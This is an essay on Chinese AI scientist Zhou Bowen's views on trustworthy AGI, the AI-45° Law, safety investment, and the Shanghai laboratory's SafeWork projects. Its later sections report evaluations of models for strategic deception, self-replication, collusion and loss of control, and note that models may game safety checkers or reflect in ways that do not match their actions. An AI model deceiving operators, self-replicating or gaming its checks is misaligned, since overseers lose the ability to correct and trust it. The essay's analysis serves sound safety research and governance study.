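# Zhou Bowen's public views on trustworthy AGI and AI safety governance

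## Who Zhou Bowen is and what he said before 2024

Zhou Bowen (周伯文) is a Chinese computer scientist who has directed the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory since 2024. He works towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work across fields at or above human level. He argues that research on AI safety has fallen far behind research on AI capability. His goal is AGI whose safety keeps pace with its capability, which he calls "trustworthy AGI".

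Zhou began making his argument about safety publicly fairly recently. Until 2024 he mostly discussed the risks of AI as a technology executive would, focusing on products that fail on unfamiliar inputs, treat some customers unfairly or leak personal data. He already used the word "trustworthy" for the remedy, so the word refers to rather different concerns in his earlier and later statements.

### From IBM to a state laboratory

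Zhou studied at the University of Science and Technology of China and took his doctorate at the University of Colorado Boulder. labindex's *Zhou Bowen (周伯文)*, an online directory entry, lists him at IBM from 2003 to 2017. By the end he was chief scientist of the Watson Group, which sold AI services to businesses, and head of IBM's research on the foundations of AI. His field was language. The first papers listed on his faculty research page, Tsinghua University's *Bowen Zhou*, are about summarising text and "self-attention", a technique that today's large language models depend on to work out which words in a passage bear on which others.

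In 2017 he moved to JD.com, one of China's largest online retailers, to found its AI research institute, and he rose to run the company's cloud and AI business. He left in November 2021, according to a press report that Tsinghua University reproduces. He then started Frontis (衔远科技), which uses language models to help businesses decide what goods to make and how to market them. In 2022 he took a chair at Tsinghua. Zhou joined the competition for talent that ChatGPT set off in China. Pandaily's *Former JD.com Technology Head Seeks Talent for Chinese Version of ChatGPT* records his public call for scientists on 26 February 2023. He took over the Shanghai laboratory in 2024, after the death of its founding director, Tang Xiao'ou.

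The laboratory builds large models and studies their dangers. *Profile*, published by MERICS, a German institute for research on China, classes it among the country's "New R&D Institutes", state-backed laboratories that attract leading researchers and have ample computing power and money. Its staff have published tests of whether language models respect human values, withstand deliberate attacks and refuse to help with weapons of mass destruction, and they lead Chinese work on technical standards for such models. Around the end of 2024, MERICS also placed laboratories of this kind at the front of Chinese AI development, ahead of companies. That ranking soon looked outdated, because in January 2025 a model from DeepSeek, a private company, changed the world's opinion of Chinese AI.

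A laboratory director has a voice in Chinese policy because academics carry many of the policy ideas that reach the leadership and often advise senior officials directly (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*). The paper is about the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that debuted in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The Shanghai laboratory is a member. The association itself appears to test no models, but several members do, including the laboratory. They check whether models produce output that the government considers harmful to China's image, and whether they help with making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues add that the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear.

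This is evidence more of the laboratory's standing than of Zhou's own. Singer and colleagues profile four people as builders of the association: the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan, the former diplomat Fu Ying and the AI researcher Zeng Yi. Zhou is not among them, and it is unclear how much access he has to senior officials.

### How to read a state scientist's words

The head of a Chinese state institution cannot say whatever he likes. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay in the newsletter Logogram, reports that experts who understand the system generally avoid contradicting Communist Party guidelines, and that prominent ones sometimes repeat a message on instruction, whether or not they agree with it. But where the leadership has not settled on a view, experts have considerable freedom, and what they choose to raise is some indication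 of what they think. The essay rejects the theory that Chinese talk of AI safety is staged for foreigners, because most of the statements it draws on are in Chinese, many come from speeches to audiences in China, and nobody promoted them abroad. It finds it more plausible that some experts take up safety to join a global class of far-sighted technologists, especially when their engagement with the subject is recent and slight.

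This suggests a rough way to weigh the evidence of Zhou's views. His use of official language is weak evidence, since he would probably have to use it whatever he believed. A specific complaint about how AI developers spend their money is stronger evidence, and so is the research he funds. His silence on a subject is weak evidence in either direction.

### Narrow, broad and general AI

Zhou dates his serious thinking about AGI to 2015 and 2016. The fullest account of the scheme is Zheng (2024), in *WAIC 2024| 专家:通专融合是通往通用人工智能的战略路径*, a Chinese news report of a talk he gave in July 2024 at the World AI Conference, China's main annual AI conference. Zhou distinguishes narrow AI, which does one kind of task, from what he calls broad AI, and holds that AGI can only come by way of the latter. Broad AI has three marks:

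- It is self-supervised: it learns from raw data without labels that people have added.
- It works end to end, with one model going from the raw input to the final output.
- It is generative, producing new text or images, where older systems sorted inputs into categories.

Zhou himself gave these dates years later, but his research from that time gives them some support. In an interview with the trade publication AI Technology Review, *Dialogue丨Zhou Bowen* (2023), he said he had been dissatisfied with his 2015 models because they learned which words mattered by working back from a given answer, like a student who asks the teacher to mark the key passages before an exam. Such a model gets better at the problem it was trained on but generalises badly. In his next paper, finished in 2016, he and his co-authors had the model read a text several times and learn its structure from the text alone,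 without a particular task. Zhou regarded that as a step towards general AI.

In *Trustworthy AI*, an essay for JD.com's corporate blog, Zhou (2020) compared AI to an ocean and wrote that "we are still only walking on the beach". He added that most achievements so far had relied on huge quantities of labelled data, and that learning without labels was in its infancy.

By 2024 Zhou believed that broad AI had arrived but was gaining expert skill too slowly. In the talk that Zheng reports, he began with game-playing machines, from the chess computer Deep Blue to the Go program AlphaGo, which beat the best human players but could do nothing else. He said that the Transformer, the 2017 design that underlies modern language models, then made AI much more general, but that expert skill improved only slowly afterwards while the energy and data required rose steeply. Zhou concluded that progress towards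 AGI has two dimensions, generality and expertise, and that a model needs both. He estimated that the valuable region begins where a model outperforms 90 per cent of professionals at their own work while keeping the wide range of broad AI. He said that this figure came from an analysis of past productivity gains. Zheng does not reproduce the analysis, so the figure is better taken as a target than as a finding.

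His plan for getting there has three layers. The lowest consists of general models with stronger mathematical and causal reasoning. In the middle, general and specialist models learn from each other. At the top, AI systems gather their own data in real or simulated environments and improve through feedback. Zhou saw an earlier start to this self-improvement as one advantage of the approach. He gave economic and scientific reasons for it, and discussed safety elsewhere at the same conference.

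### What "trustworthy AI" meant at JD.com

The 2020 essay is also the earliest of these texts on risk, and its tone is reassuring. Zhou wrote that people worry about AI because they do not understand it, because they fear falling behind, or because regulation is late, and that there is no need to panic if society faces those worries. He compared regulating AI to regulating cars. Ford brought out the Model T in 1908, he wrote, and the United States took more than sixty years to issue formal rules on seat belts, but people benefited from cars throughout. He did want rules for AI, agreed on jointly by countries. Still, the comparison is odd in an argument about safety, because it leaves out the people who died in car crashes during those years.

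He then listed six dimensions of trustworthy AI: fairness, accountability and value alignment, which expressed social responsibility, and robustness, reproducibility and explainability, which posed the technical problems. Sina Technology's *京东周伯文谈AI挑战* (2020) reported that he gave the same six in November 2020 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, where he called trustworthy AI the next step for the field. The term was also becoming policy language. The *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), published by CAICT, a state think tank, and JD Explore Academy, a research arm of Zhou's employer, opened with President Xi Jinping's call for AI that is secure, reliable and controllable. It also advised caution in AGI research, but that advice came from the two institutions, and it would be a stretch to credit Zhou with it.

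The mature version of the idea appears in a long survey that eight JD.com researchers wrote in 2021 and 2022, with Zhou as corresponding author. *ACM Computing Surveys* published it in 2023. *Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021) begins by criticising developers for judging a system by its accuracy and little else. It adds eight properties: robustness, generalisation, explainability, transparency, reproducibility, fairness, privacy and accountability. Value alignment is no longer a separate item on the list but part of accountability, as a duty to justify a system's design and operation by human values.

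Their example of poor robustness is a face scanner that someone can get past by wearing glasses with a specially designed pattern. They illustrate fairness with an employer choosing from equal numbers of men and women. One standard requires the same rate of hiring for both sexes. Another requires the same rate among qualified men and qualified women. A third requires that the same proportion of selected men and selected women be qualified. In some circumstances no system can meet all three, so someone has to choose which to apply.

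Much of the survey covers the whole life of a product, from data preparation through algorithm design, development and deployment to later management, because a fault at any stage can undo the care taken at the others. To make a system more robust, for instance, a company might clean its training data, choose an algorithm that resists attack, watch for anomalies once the product is in use and audit it later. Li and colleagues also warn that a developer cannot make a system trustworthy by improving each property separately, because improving one can harm another. Training a model to resist attack tends to lower its overall accuracy and can make it less fair, and publishing how it works can help attackers.

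Two passages resemble positions Zhou took later. Li and colleagues ask the industry to shift from "performance-driven" to "trust-driven" AI and accept that the change will slow development and raise its cost. They also reject the idea that AI is a race between countries, calling progress under closer international collaboration "far from a zero-sum game".

Li and colleagues say little about losing control of an AI system. The risks they list for large pre-trained models, the forerunners of today's chatbots, are that outsiders cannot reproduce the training, that companies building on a model inherit its biases, and that the model may repeat private details such as addresses. They come closest to the question of control in a short passage on fail-safe mechanisms. Its examples are a drone that lands safely after a fault and a driverless car that comes to a stop, which are responses to malfunctions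 rather than to systems that deceive their operators or resist correction.

### Zhou in 2023

In 2023 the Chinese debate moved on to catastrophic risk. Singer and colleagues report that Chinese academics and industry leaders signed a statement in May that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and that Chinese officials joined the British government's safety summit at Bletchley Park in November. Huang Tiejun, who headed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the largest models.

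Little of what Zhou himself said about risk in 2023 is on record, and most of it comes from his interview with AI Technology Review. He was then running Frontis, and he talked mainly about interaction. He said that an assistant learns nothing from fetching a glass of water on command, but a student grows wiser when a teacher helps with the difficulties of an essay, and that AI should learn from people as the student does. He described alignment in similar terms, with people conveying their will to the AI and breaking a task down together with it, so that it learns to carry out what they want. He expected this kind of learning to bring more technical and ethical challenges. In the rough English translation, he warns that "it will not be easy to keep the bottom line in the end", but he does not describe what crossing that line would look like.

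Zhou called his research programme "3+1", meaning three lines of work with trustworthy AI as their base and long-term goal. The three were models that combine several kinds of data, collaboration between people and machines, and AI that evolves along with its environment. In the interview he also described a flywheel in which AI discovers new knowledge, the knowledge helps people design better AI, and the better AI discovers more. He called this a virtuous circle and did not warn about it.

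### The AI-45° Law and a new meaning for an old word

The idea for which Zhou is now best known dates from July 2024, and a position paper developed it further that December. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu et al., 2024), with Zhou again as corresponding author, describes a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other. Ideally, the paper argues, the two improve at the same rate, along a 45-degree line. It accepts some deviation within a defined range but places safety at present far below the line. The "law" is thus a recommendation about how AI should develop, not a description of how it has developed. The Logogram essay points out that METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, had published a similar graph shortly before Zhou's first speech on the subject and may have influenced him.

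Yang and colleagues still use the term "trustworthiness", which they treat in a footnote as a broad form of safety, but the dangers they describe are new. They adopt a list of "red lines" from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists: autonomous replication or improvement, seeking power, helping to develop weapons, cyberattacks and deception. They warn of outcomes that could threaten humanity's existence. The red lines include autonomous improvement, which Zhou had presented as an advantage of his road to AGI as late as July 2024. The two positions are compatible if people control the process, but he had not previously emphasized that condition.

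The final version of China's rules on generative AI, issued in July 2023, also called for equal emphasis on development and safety. A 45-degree line represents nearly the same idea, so the principle alone is poor evidence of Zhou's private convictions. His complaint that safety lags far behind is better evidence, because official policy does not require anyone to say so.

The Logogram essay describes Zhou's public engagement with AI safety as more recent than his interest in AGI. That is a fair description of his concern about losing control of AI, but less so of his concern about the reliability and fairness of AI products, which he had been writing about since at least 2020. The essay does not attribute his newer concern to a wish for status, and it credits him with backing one of the largest and best groups of AI safety researchers in China.

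## The 2024 case for investing in safety research

Zhou gave two speeches on 4 July 2024, the opening day of the World AI Conference. In one, which Zheng reported, he set out his proposed path to AGI. In the other, to the full conference, he argued that AI development had become lopsided because far too little was being invested in safety. The most detailed account of the second speech is a newspaper report by Gao, Ye and colleagues (2024), *让人工智能既“聪明”又可信*.

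### The argument of 4 July

Zhou began with the risks that worry the public, in order of how much attention they get: data leaks, misuse, privacy and copyright; malicious use to produce forgeries and disinformation; bias and discrimination; and damage to employment and other parts of the social system. He ended with loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, which he described as something that happens in science-fiction films. Because he ranked the risks by public attention, we cannot infer from the order which he thought most serious. *China spearheads collaborative, inclusive agenda for global AI governance* (2024), a report by Zhou Zhou, You and colleagues for the state news agency Xinhua, quotes much the same list but ends with employment.

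He then said that these risks had begun to appear but were still mostly potential. In 2020 he had told readers of JD.com's blog that there was no need to panic about AI. Now he said that preventing the risks would take a joint effort, with more work from scientists. To support this, he cited the May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Gao and colleagues paraphrased him as referring only to the risks AI brings, without mentioning extinction, and it is unclear whether he or the newspaper softened the wording. The statement is evidence that many experts were worried, but not of how likely a catastrophe is.

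To explain the worry, Zhou showed a graph. Capability, on the horizontal axis, was growing exponentially. On the vertical axis he put safety techniques such as red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its faults), safety labels, guardrails and evaluations. He called this work scattered and fragmented, and said that it comes after the fact. AI was therefore developing with a limp, and he blamed a huge difference in investment. He compared the two fields on four points:

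- how systematic the research is;
- how much talent is concentrated in it;
- how strongly commercial motives drive it;
- how much computing power goes into it.

On all four, he said, safety was far behind.

Specialists supported the part about fragmentation. Concordia AI (2024), a Beijing AI safety organisation, held a forum at the conference the next day. Speakers there, including a senior scientist from Zhou's laboratory, agreed that existing safety evaluations were insufficient and ad hoc. A separate panel agreed that existing alignment techniques could not ensure that models were safe. Concordia AI chose the speakers, who were presumably more worried than the average researcher, but they also knew the methods.

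The inference from "safety lags" to "safety lacks investment" is less secure. Safety might lag because its problems are harder, in which case the same money buys less progress. Money also can't fix every one of the four points. A funder can pay for researchers and computing power, but a field becomes systematic only when somebody has good ideas about how to organise it.

Zhou proposed a "causal ladder" with three stages. In the first, developers train a model to match human preferences. In the second, they intervene in the system to find out what causes its behaviour. In the third, the system examines the effects and risks of its own actions. He said that the field was mostly at the first stage and in places trying the second. Five months later, the position paper on the AI-45° Law placed OpenAI's new reasoning model o1 partly at the third. The Logogram essay points out some odd placements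 of techniques on the ladder and concludes that the ladder indicates areas of research without giving a detailed plan. The lack of a detailed plan weakens the case for funding, though it is perhaps forgivable in a conference speech.

### Loss of control, a day later

Zhou gave the closing remarks at Concordia AI's forum on 5 July. According to Concordia AI's summary, he warned that as the technology approaches "SuperAI", risks would increase from systemic effects on society, malicious use and potential loss of control. His earlier references to films and copyright do not appear in the summary. He again asked for a better balance of investment between capability and safety, and this time also asked countries to share safety technology.

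A change of audience probably explains most of the difference. The plenary was a state occasion opened by the premier, while the forum was for people who already worried about advanced AI. Concordia AI shares that worry, so its summary may give the point more prominence than Zhou did.

Zhou was also roughly in step with the ministers around him, so his statement was not politically daring. At the same conference, the science minister, Yin Hejun, said that AI must always remain subject to human oversight. Premier Li Qiang had talked about red lines for AI at Davos that January, as Concordia AI recorded in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Zhou mentioned AI loss of control two years before President Xi Jinping is known to have done so. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comment, dates Xi's first known mention to July 2026 and expresses doubt that he meant by it what AI safety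 researchers mean.

### Nuclear fusion and public goods

According to MERICS's account of the plenary speech, Zhou also compared AGI with nuclear fusion and claimed that safety is a global public good. The account does not give his reasoning for either idea, and Gao and colleagues mention neither.

Fusion releases enormous energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Hydrogen bombs have used it since the 1950s, but a fusion power station has to keep extremely hot fuel under control, which engineers have spent decades trying to do. The comparison most likely means that AGI could also be enormously powerful and is worth having only under control. If so, research on control is part of building AGI and should be funded as such.

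However, the analogy fails in an important respect because fusion and AI developers have different commercial incentives. If a fusion reactor loses control of its fuel, it stops and its owner has nothing to sell, so the builders have every reason to solve the problem. Many AI companies sell models whose behaviour they do not fully understand.

Some safety research is what economists call a public good, something that people can enjoy without paying and that one person's use does not diminish, such as a lighthouse. Markets tend to supply too little of these goods. If a company discovers how to detect deception in AI models and publishes the method, its competitors benefit without paying, and so does everyone whom a deceptive model might have harmed. This would explain why Zhou counted weak commercial incentives among the causes of the imbalance, and it is an argument for public funding. The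 argument does not apply to all safety work. A company will pay for a filter that stops its chatbot from embarrassing it, because the company gets most of the benefit.

Like Zhou, Chinese and Western scientists who met in Venice in September 2024 called AI safety a "global public good", according to Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024). Zhou spoke at that meeting. Chinese leaders use similar words to mean something different. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that Li Qiang, opening the 2025 conference, called for AI itself to be an international public good. He meant mainly that poorer countries should have access to it.

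### How much would be enough?

Others at the 5 July forum proposed a budget share for safety, but neither Gao and colleagues nor Concordia AI reports one from Zhou. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who leads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, wanted 10 per cent of AI research and development to go to safety and security. Ji Weidong, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported one-third. The closest figure from Zhou's side came from Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai laboratory, a co-author of the AI-45° paper, who said capability and safety should advance at a ratio of roughly 1:1.

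The ratio compares progress, not money, so it does not necessarily require half the budget. Suppose a developer has 100 million yuan a year, and a step of progress costs 20 million in capability and 5 million in safety. It can afford four steps of each, spending 80 million on capability and 20 million on safety. If a step in safety costs 30 million instead, it can afford only two of each, and 60 million goes to safety. In general, equal progress requires safety to receive a share of *s* / (*s* + *c*), where *s* is the cost of a step in safety and *c* the cost of a step in capability. Zhang's 10 per cent is right only if a step in capability costs nine times as much as one in safety, and Ji's third only if it costs twice as much.

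Zhou also believes that safety already lags behind capability. If the first developer, whose safety research is cheap, starts with safety three steps below the line and has to catch up within the year, its money pays for 3.4 steps of capability and 6.4 of safety. Safety's share of the budget rises from 20 to 32 per cent.

All of these costs are invented, because there is no agreed unit for a step of safety. Without one, a laboratory director cannot use the 45-degree line to decide what to spend. A fixed share is cruder, but an auditor could check it once someone had decided what counts. The Chinese term for AI safety, 人工智能安全, also covers security, or protecting AI systems from attack, so a company might reach 10 per cent largely through ordinary cybersecurity.

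### What is known about spending

Chinese experts were discussing minimum funding for safety research before Zhou's speech, according to *The State of AI Safety in China*, which Concordia AI published in May 2024. The report counted nearly 15 papers a month by Chinese researchers on the safety of the most advanced AI over the previous six months, up from an average of 6 a month in the seven months before that. It identified 11 research groups with a sustained output, most of them in universities, and found little work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

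These figures show a small field growing fast. They do not measure spending, and without a matching count for capability research they cannot establish the size of the gap. Zhou's claim that safety gets much less is very plausible, and I know of no serious researcher who disputes it, but in these speeches he relied on his expert judgement and gave no number to support it.

Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025), a promotional feature from a state outlet, reports that Zhou's laboratory had evaluated the safety of nearly a hundred large models and trained more than 200 Shanghai companies in safety. It repeats that investment in safety lags far behind, but does not report how the laboratory divides its staff and computing power between safety and building models, which would be a better test of Zhou's commitment than his speeches.

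Zhou still compares favourably with Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Huang has called for as much investment in responding to risks as in development, but doubted that it would happen. The Logogram essay notes that his academy, unlike Zhou's laboratory, has not been a major producer of safety research.

### The warning against too much safety

In the plenary speech, Zhou said that safety could fluctuate in the short term but should not stay below the 45-degree line for long. He said it should not stay above the line for long either, because that would hold back development and industrial use.

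People who worry about catastrophe will object that spending too little on safety is worse than spending too much. A society that spends too much gets useful products later and can change its mind, but one that spends too little may lose control of a system and get no second chance. If so, the sensible policy is to stay above the line on purpose, at least while nobody can measure where it is. Zhou's wording gives this objection some support, since in the same speech he asked for a technical approach that puts safety first while allowing performance to keep growing.

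The upper limit did not affect his advice in 2024, because he placed safety so far below the line that it needed to rise with or without a limit. The limit could matter later, because a company that wants to cut its safety budget could justify the cut merely by claiming that safety had reached the line.

By July 2026 he was using a different image for the same idea. In an interview with the news outlet The Paper (2026), he compared pursuing both development and safety to climbing a mountain, where each step up needs a safe foothold. He preferred this to the older view of the two as a tug of war. Climbers should not ignore danger to reach the top, he said, or stand still for the sake of safety. National Business Daily (2026) reported the same image as an explanation of the 45-degree principle. Taken literally, the image is stricter than the principle, because the graph permits a spell below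 the line if safety catches up afterwards, while a climber who misses a foothold may not be able to recover.

### After the speech

In its Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the July 2025 conference, the Chinese government called for more investment in research to make AI safer. Zhou had asked for this, but so had other Chinese experts, and there is no good evidence that his speech was the reason. The plan was a diplomatic document addressed to all countries, and it had no budget.

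Chinese companies seem to have changed little. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), which draws on conversations around the July 2026 conference, found that the country's frontier developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority. The rules they follow mainly cover information security and politically sensitive content. Loss of control was largely absent from the developers' priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. A Chinese developer could therefore spend a lot on what it calls safety and do very little about the dangers Zhou named on 5 July 2024.

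Several people Graylin met blamed American restrictions on advanced chips, saying that a laboratory short of computing power will cut corners on testing. They have an interest in saying so, since they want the restrictions lifted. But the claim fits Zhou's point about computing power, because a company with too few chips will probably use them first for work that brings in revenue.

Funding was still a concern in September 2026, when Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, said in Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026) that global funding for AI safety research was far from adequate. He compared AI with nuclear power, where, according to this English account, most research funding goes to safety. The Chinese version of the interview gives a figure of 95 per cent, but this is no basis for a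 target because it was the reporter's guess in answer to a question that Zhang recalled from a scientists' meeting. Zhang thought that competing countries and companies would not restrain themselves, and wanted international supervision to put safety ahead of competition.

Zhou was still objecting that companies build their models first and add guardrails later. In June 2026, Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026) reported on an article in which he made this complaint, published in the official magazine of China's internet regulator.

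## Building safety in, 2025 and 2026

Zhou proposes to address the guardrail problem by starting safety work earlier, which he calls moving from "make AI safe" to "make safe AI". The Logogram essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* treats this as his version of safety by design. Developers would make safety a goal of training rather than put filters around a model already trained to be capable, so the model would stay safe wherever it runs. Zhou had already complained in 2024 that safety work comes after the fact, but he had said less about what to do instead.

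On a panel at the World AI Conference on 26 July 2025, Zhou said that AI is general-purpose, easy to copy and often open source, so research should aim at "endogenous safety", according to China Electronics News (2025) in *全球专家论道AI*. The newspaper explained the term by comparing an immune system with a firewall. Zhou's reason is a good one, because a filter on a developer's server protects only the people who use that server, and anyone who runs a copy of the model elsewhere can leave the filter out.

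In 2026 Zhou made this argument in *China Cyberspace*, the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Trivium China reported in June that his article called on the country to stop treating AI safety as an afterthought. The choice of magazine matters because the Administration sets the safety tests that Chinese models must pass. If a test covers only a model's output, the easiest way to pass is probably to add a filter, so the regulator may itself be encouraging developers to treat safety as an afterthought.

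A company can update a guardrail such as a filter within hours of learning about a new attack, while retraining a large model takes much longer. A separate filter can also catch some failures that training missed. Zhou's argument is therefore stronger against relying on guardrails alone than against using them at all.

Zhou's article also leaves open what developers should build in. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26*, a newsletter issue on Chinese AI, points out that a substantial part of the Administration's tests checks for agreement with the Communist Party's definition of safety. A company could read the article, train political obedience into its model from the start and say that it had made safe AI.

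### The July 2025 keynote

Zhou gave his own keynote on the day of the panel, at a session on the frontiers of science. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025) also dates the session to 26 July. He proposed a scale for AGI from L1 to L5, with a safety standard for each level. At L4, which he called "Architect", a system outperforms 99 per cent of human experts in many fields. According to Concordia AI, he said such a system should have "evolutionary reflective capabilities" to keep it safe. This seems to mean that the system examines its own conduct and keeps improving as a result, which would put it on the third stage of his causal ladder.

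The capability half of the scale is not very original. Researchers at Google DeepMind published a five-level scale in 2023 whose fourth level also starts at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Pairing capability levels with safety standards is more useful than the 45-degree line, because a developer can at least ask whether an L4 system has the safeguards that L4 requires.

Capability at L4 is a test result, while safety is a description of what the system should be able to do. A system might reflect on its actions at length and reach bad conclusions, or write reflections that do not match what it then does. A usable standard would have to specify how well the reflection must work and who checks it.

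Zhou also announced SafeWork, his laboratory's family of safety projects. Concordia AI describes four of them:

- SafeWork-F1 is a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models, which the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI.
- SafeWork-V1 applies formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, to code that AI agents write.
- SafeWork-T1 is a platform for training safe reasoning models faster.
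- SafeWork-R1 is a reasoning model that handles both text and images.

The government was receptive, at least in public. Huo Fupeng, an official at China's main economic planning agency, praised the 45-degree law at another session of the conference as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier AI safety. WIRED reported from the same conference that Zhou suggested the government could help monitor commercial AI models for vulnerabilities.

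That suggestion fits built-in safety fairly well, because customers can see that a chatbot refuses a request but not whether the refusal comes from training or from a filter that somebody could switch off. An inspector with access to the model could find out. Zhou had an institutional interest in the proposal, since his laboratory already tests models and would be an obvious candidate for the job. The proposal would also give the state more power over companies, and the same inspector could look for politically unwelcome answers.

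### Is SafeWork-R1 built differently?

SafeWork-R1 is the laboratory's main attempt to show that safety and capability can grow together. The laboratory started with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a finished model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and first trained it to imitate worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. It then used reinforcement learning, in which automatic checkers scored the model's answers and training made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Separate checkers covered safety, values and knowledge.

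The laboratory reported an average improvement of about 47 per cent over the original Qwen model on safety tests, with no loss of general ability. This is some evidence for Zhou's approach, because people often assume that a safer model must be less useful, and Zhou had warned of such trade-offs in the survey he co-wrote at JD.com. But the tests mostly measure how a model handles harmful or sensitive requests, so a good score is little evidence of whether a much more capable system would deceive its operators.

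The Logogram essay's more basic criticism is that SafeWork-R1's training shows no obvious fundamental difference from the ordinary training of leading language models. It used imitation followed by reinforcement learning with automatic scoring. Research on safety by design usually looks for different architectures or basic methods, such as models whose workings people can understand or whose behaviour comes with mathematical guarantees.

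This criticism is stronger because SafeWork-R1 started from Qwen, which had acquired most of its knowledge and abilities before the Shanghai laboratory began safety training. The laboratory trained safety into the model itself, which goes further than adding a guardrail, but it did so afterwards. By Zhou's own distinction, this looks more like making AI safe than making safe AI.

The safety checkers can also be wrong. In mathematics, a checker can compare an answer with the correct one, but for safety the checker is usually another model that judges whether an answer is acceptable. A model trained against it learns to satisfy the checker, even where its judgments are wrong. The method is therefore only as good as the laboratory's ability to recognise safe behaviour, which is still an unsolved problem for systems more capable than their developers.

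### Eighteen models in three zones

SafeWork's second main product measures AI risks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which Zhou co-authored, assessed 18 leading Chinese and foreign models in seven areas: cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research and development, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

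Each area has a yellow line, which is an early warning, and a red line, which marks intolerable risk. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it with routine monitoring. A model between the lines is in the yellow zone and needs stronger precautions and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, its development or release should stop. Zhou had suggested yellow and red lines in 2024, and a year later his laboratory added tests for them.

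None of the 18 models crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow line for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models were in the yellow zone for self-replication or deception, and most models were in it for persuasion because they were effective at influencing people. Chen and colleagues could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

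The headline result was reassuring, but the yellow results meant that most of the leading models of mid-2025 needed a controlled release by the laboratory's own standard. Several of these were open-weight models that anyone could already download. AI has also improved a great deal since July 2025, especially at cyberattacks, so a green result from then is no evidence about a model released in late 2026.

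Zhou's faculty page says that international AI safety institutions have adopted the work, but does not name any. Lingua Sinica notes that a paper the laboratory published in English that July, apparently this one, did not count politically sensitive answers as a safety risk. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, took the paper's choice of risks as a sign that China cares about the same AI safety risks as Americans do. The paper is good evidence that researchers in Shanghai care about them, but much weaker evidence about the Chinese state, whose own tests cover political content extensively.

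### Science as the final test

By 2026 Zhou was devoting much of his public speaking to science. In January he gave an hour-long invited talk at AAAI, a large AI research conference, where he argued that scientific discovery is the ultimate test of AI. In July he summed up his view as "Research is the next Coding".

Zhou told National Business Daily that AI had advanced much faster in programming than in research. The share of usable AI-written code had risen from under 5 per cent to over 88 per cent in a year and a half. In research, AI completed only about 3 per cent of real tasks from start to finish, and this had barely improved in more than a year. On an evaluation that his laboratory had designed with 100 scientists from ten fields, nearly all the best models scored below 50.

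The newspaper does not name the test behind the coding figures, but they resemble scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults for AI to fix. The best systems were already solving about half of its standard version by late 2024, and a score below 5 per cent would date from early 2024 or before. If he meant this test, the improvement was real but took considerably longer than he said.

Accounts of NatureBench, another of his examples, conflict. National Business Daily reported that the best model, given all the references and data, could not reproduce the results of a single *Nature*-grade paper. The Chinese technology site 36Kr reported a score of 17.8 per cent. Both can be right only if the score includes credit for something less than full reproduction. The 3 per cent figure has no named test. Zhou also had a motive to emphasise how much remained to be done, because his laboratory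 had just chosen research as its main line of work.

His explanation for the gap is better than his numbers. He gave it in a speech at the Pujiang Innovation Forum in Shanghai in September 2026, published as *周伯文：“AGI4S六问”之再思考，人工智能与科学发现，双轮驱动新范式变革* (2026). He said that a program passes or fails its tests at once, a machine can do the checking, and developers can learn from each failure. Research differs in three main ways. Checking a hypothesis may need a laboratory and a lot of time. Researchers seldom record failures in a form that others can reuse. The chains of reasoning are also longer, and useful feedback along the way is rare and sometimes wrong. He gave peer review as an example, since one AI conference may reject a paper that wins the best-paper prize at the next.

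Zhou thought AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had no successor for similar reasons. Predicting protein shapes involves a huge but searchable space of answers, a clear objective and plenty of data, and few scientific problems offer all three. Zhou called AlphaFold a revolution in tools and wanted AI to become a tool of revolution, one that helps scientists think in new ways. He imagined that a present-day AI placed in 1905 might work out general relativity after studying special relativity and Riemann's geometry. Researchers could try a version of this by training a model only on texts from before 1905.

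### The Navier–Stokes proof

In July Zhou said that AI was still far from being able to travel from the known to the unknown. But in his September speech he described how ten thousand AI agents, working for 88 hours, had produced a proof of the existence and smoothness of solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Zhou noted that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, had not yet finally confirmed the proof, and he said only that AI was approaching the answer.

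If the institute confirms the proof, it will count against that statement. Solving a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations requires long reasoning and new ideas, and Zhou had named long reasoning as one of the abilities that research would force AI to develop. Mathematics is also research, so a general claim that AI is cold at research would no longer hold.

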